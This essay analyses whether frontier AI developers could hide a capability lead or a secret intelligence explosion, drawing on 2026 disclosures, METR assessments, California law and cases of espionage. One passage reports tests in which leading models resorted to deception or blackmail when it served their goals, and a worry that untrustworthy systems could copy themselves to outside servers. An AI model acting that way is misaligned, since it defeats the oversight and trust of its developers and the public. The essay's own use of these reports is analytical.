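Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that leading models typically spend months inside a company before the public can use them. Much of that time goes on safety testing. But they expected this delay to grow, because a company whose AI speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors.

One estimate of the gap is much smaller. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for some unreleased models, and METR plotted them alongside the public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, noticed that two of the unreleased models beat public models with the same dates by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. Scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so the difference was worth

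*1.65 ÷ 29 × 52 ≈ 3 weeks of progress*

This covers only two models. Mythos was first used internally 15 weeks before the June release, which suggests that the gap can be several times larger.

Neither figure measures a lead over rivals, who have unreleased models of their own. A company that hides its best model can't be sure whether it is ahead, or by how much.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

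On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. The measure was log-perplexity:

*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next)*

OpenAI tested 13 models on its own unpublished code and measured their loss, where lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times faster. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as the formula assumes, the typical probability of the right answer rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year after it.

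The public therefore got the numbers about nine months after the acceleration began. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed them as rare openness from a closed company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

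It is debatable how much of this had been secret. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that an OpenAI executive had publicly described a model from about March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's earlier struggles to scale up pretraining were also widely known. An attentive rival could have guessed that a jump was coming, but not how large it would be.

The log-perplexity curve could also mislead a rival who saw nothing else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same log-perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity does not measure.

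Anthropic's disclosures were more guarded. Between August and October 2026, it gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

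Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a confidential version that it might well have passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

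*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, argues that outsiders could see the speed-up in ordinary public benchmark scores from late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies in effect that the public scores also fit a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to believe. The two views are compatible, because outsiders could suspect a speed-up from public scores but needed inside data to confirm it.

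| What was hidden | Start | Became public | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existence of Claude Mythos | 24 February 2026 (first internal use) | 26 March 2026 | 30 days |
| Faster pretraining at OpenAI | about February 2026 | 22 November 2026 | about 9 months |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | about October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | about a year |

The last two times are overestimates, since outsiders had hints earlier and a company takes a while to recognise a new trend in its own results.

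When AI developers keep information from rivals, they can end up keeping it from legislators too. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing material "could accelerate other AI developers". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Also on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining curve, describing it as a response in kind to OpenAI's. Competitors seem to find it easier to disclose such things after a rival has done so.

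### The case for a secret research surge

These secrets were modest, and the companies gave up most of them voluntarily. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers a much bigger one, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities grow extremely fast, perhaps within months. The essay concludes that a company could plausibly keep this secret, though it probably wouldn't.

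A company might want to hide its lead because its government might shut it down or take it over, foreign spies might steal the system, and rivals might work harder if they knew. Events in June 2026 made the fear of government intervention more concrete. Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic shut off access to its new Mythos-class models three days after releasing them, because the Trump administration had put them under export controls. A company that had kept its best model to itself would have had no release for the government to interrupt.

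The essay's main argument is that AI systems could replace most of the people who might talk, leaving a very small team to direct them. The company could also control its AI systems' memories and communications far more tightly than any government has controlled its scientists.

That assumes the AI systems would follow instructions. Delaney and Acharya cite tests in which all 16 leading models Anthropic examined resorted to deception or even blackmail when it served their goals. They also worry that an untrustworthy system could copy itself to outside servers. AI systems that behave this way could inadvertently expose their developer.

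It also assumes that few people would still know, which was not true in October 2026. METR was still mainly describing AI that helped human researchers, with early signs of more independent work. Brinsa mentions polls on Anthropic's internal chat system in which staff estimated how much faster AI made them. If a company can poll its staff about a speed-up, many of them know about it.

### Investors, customers and staff

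Money is an obstacle because investors like to see a product and growing revenue. The 2025 essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as its main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel at about $21 billion in today's money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But the Channel Tunnel didn't have to be kept secret, and investors asked for tens of billions would want to know what they were buying. They also have their own interests. Masnick reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government to the problem behind the June export controls.

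Customers are a weaker safeguard. A company needs their payments and may need them to use its newest model so that it can improve it, but it could sell a cheaper, weaker model and keep the best one for its own research. Customers wouldn't notice as long as the model they bought was competitive.

An employee who objects could reveal everything, but people outside might not believe it. They have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and a post announcing that the intelligence explosion had begun would sound like another. One commenter on the essay thought a whistleblower would need internal documents or the model's own output. The reaction to METR's report is some evidence of this problem. Mowshowitz remarks that people with inside information had been loudly warning of fast progress for some time, and that the report still surprised many readers.

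### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

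This would protect an employee who reported that a model might cause a disaster, but not one who revealed only that the company was six months ahead. The state doesn't have to publish the summaries, so the public might learn nothing.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Radar Digital reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, though its figure may leave out some of the later training that the law counts. A developer with efficient methods could in principle build a very strong model below the threshold.

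What outsiders know about a developer's lead depends largely on what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which METR reviewed, covers some unreleased models and has a section on what the company redacts. In 2025 Delaney and Acharya wanted the US government to require more information about companies' most capable internal systems.

### Could a lead be used before anyone confirmed it?

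Rivals took about ten years to confirm a typical covert weapons program, but a lead in AI may last only months. If an AI developer could hide its progress for even a fraction of those ten years, it might use its lead, and perhaps lose it, before anyone else was sure the lead existed.

Leads among released models have certainly been short. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of the models with the highest combined benchmark scores:

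| Company in front | From | Until | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | about 7 months |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | at least 5 March 2026 | at least 12 weeks |

The ten-year figure is a poor guide to companies, however, because it comes mostly from governments that had secret police or strict secrecy laws and didn't need customers. The AI secrets of 2026 lasted between a month and a year. That is still about as long as the leads lasted, but comparing ten years with a few months would suggest that secrets far outlast leads.

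Leads may also get longer. Suppose a company is one month ahead and AI then doubles its pace while its rival's stays the same. After six months it will have done 12 months' worth of work at the old pace, and its lead will have grown to

*1 + 12 − 6 = 7 months*

A lead that keeps growing could be far more valuable than one that lasts a few weeks, but it would give outsiders longer to notice. According to nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up and then take the lead.

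Whether a developer can hide its lead depends largely on how it uses that lead. Selling a better model reveals the lead at once. Using the model to attack another country's computers might reveal it too, much as the F-117 lost its remaining cover once the Air Force wanted to use the plane freely. Using the model to do more AI research leaves hardly any trace outside the company, so secrecy would help most there.

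Even then, rivals need time to respond as well as time to find out:

*time the leader has = time to detect the lead + time to respond*

If rivals would need six months to respond, hiding a model for 30 days gives its owner seven months instead of six. Responses have often been slow. The United States and Britain watched the Khan network for more than three years after they understood what it was. A company might therefore use its lead while governments that knew about it were still deciding what to do.

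Rival companies are already working as fast as they can on the assumption that someone else may be ahead, so proof might change little about what they do. Secrecy probably affects regulators, legislators and the public most, because they seldom act on suspicion.

### Rivals' spies and stolen models

All the 2026 dates are for public exposure. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service may have known sooner, as Britain and the United States knew about Biopreparat two years before the public did. Pachocki evidently thought OpenAI's competitors did not yet clearly understand its progress, but he could not know what they had learned in secret.

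AI companies have been fairly easy to break into. Delaney and Acharya list several cases. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how it designs its models. In January 2025 researchers found a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That July, an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI. RAND, a research organisation, grades AI security on five levels, and only the top one should stop the most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level two.

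Stealing a model is also much more damaging than stealing the plans for a weapon. Even with Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan spent years buying and building the machines. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief with enough suitable chips could start using it almost immediately. Spies who copied a company's best model would therefore end much of its lead, as well as the secret that it was ahead.

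A thief would still need about as many chips as the company to make equal use of a stolen model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. The stolen model would also fall behind once the company built its next one, unless the thief could use it to do research just as quickly. But a thief would have good reason to hide the theft, so the company could keep planning around a lead it no longer had.
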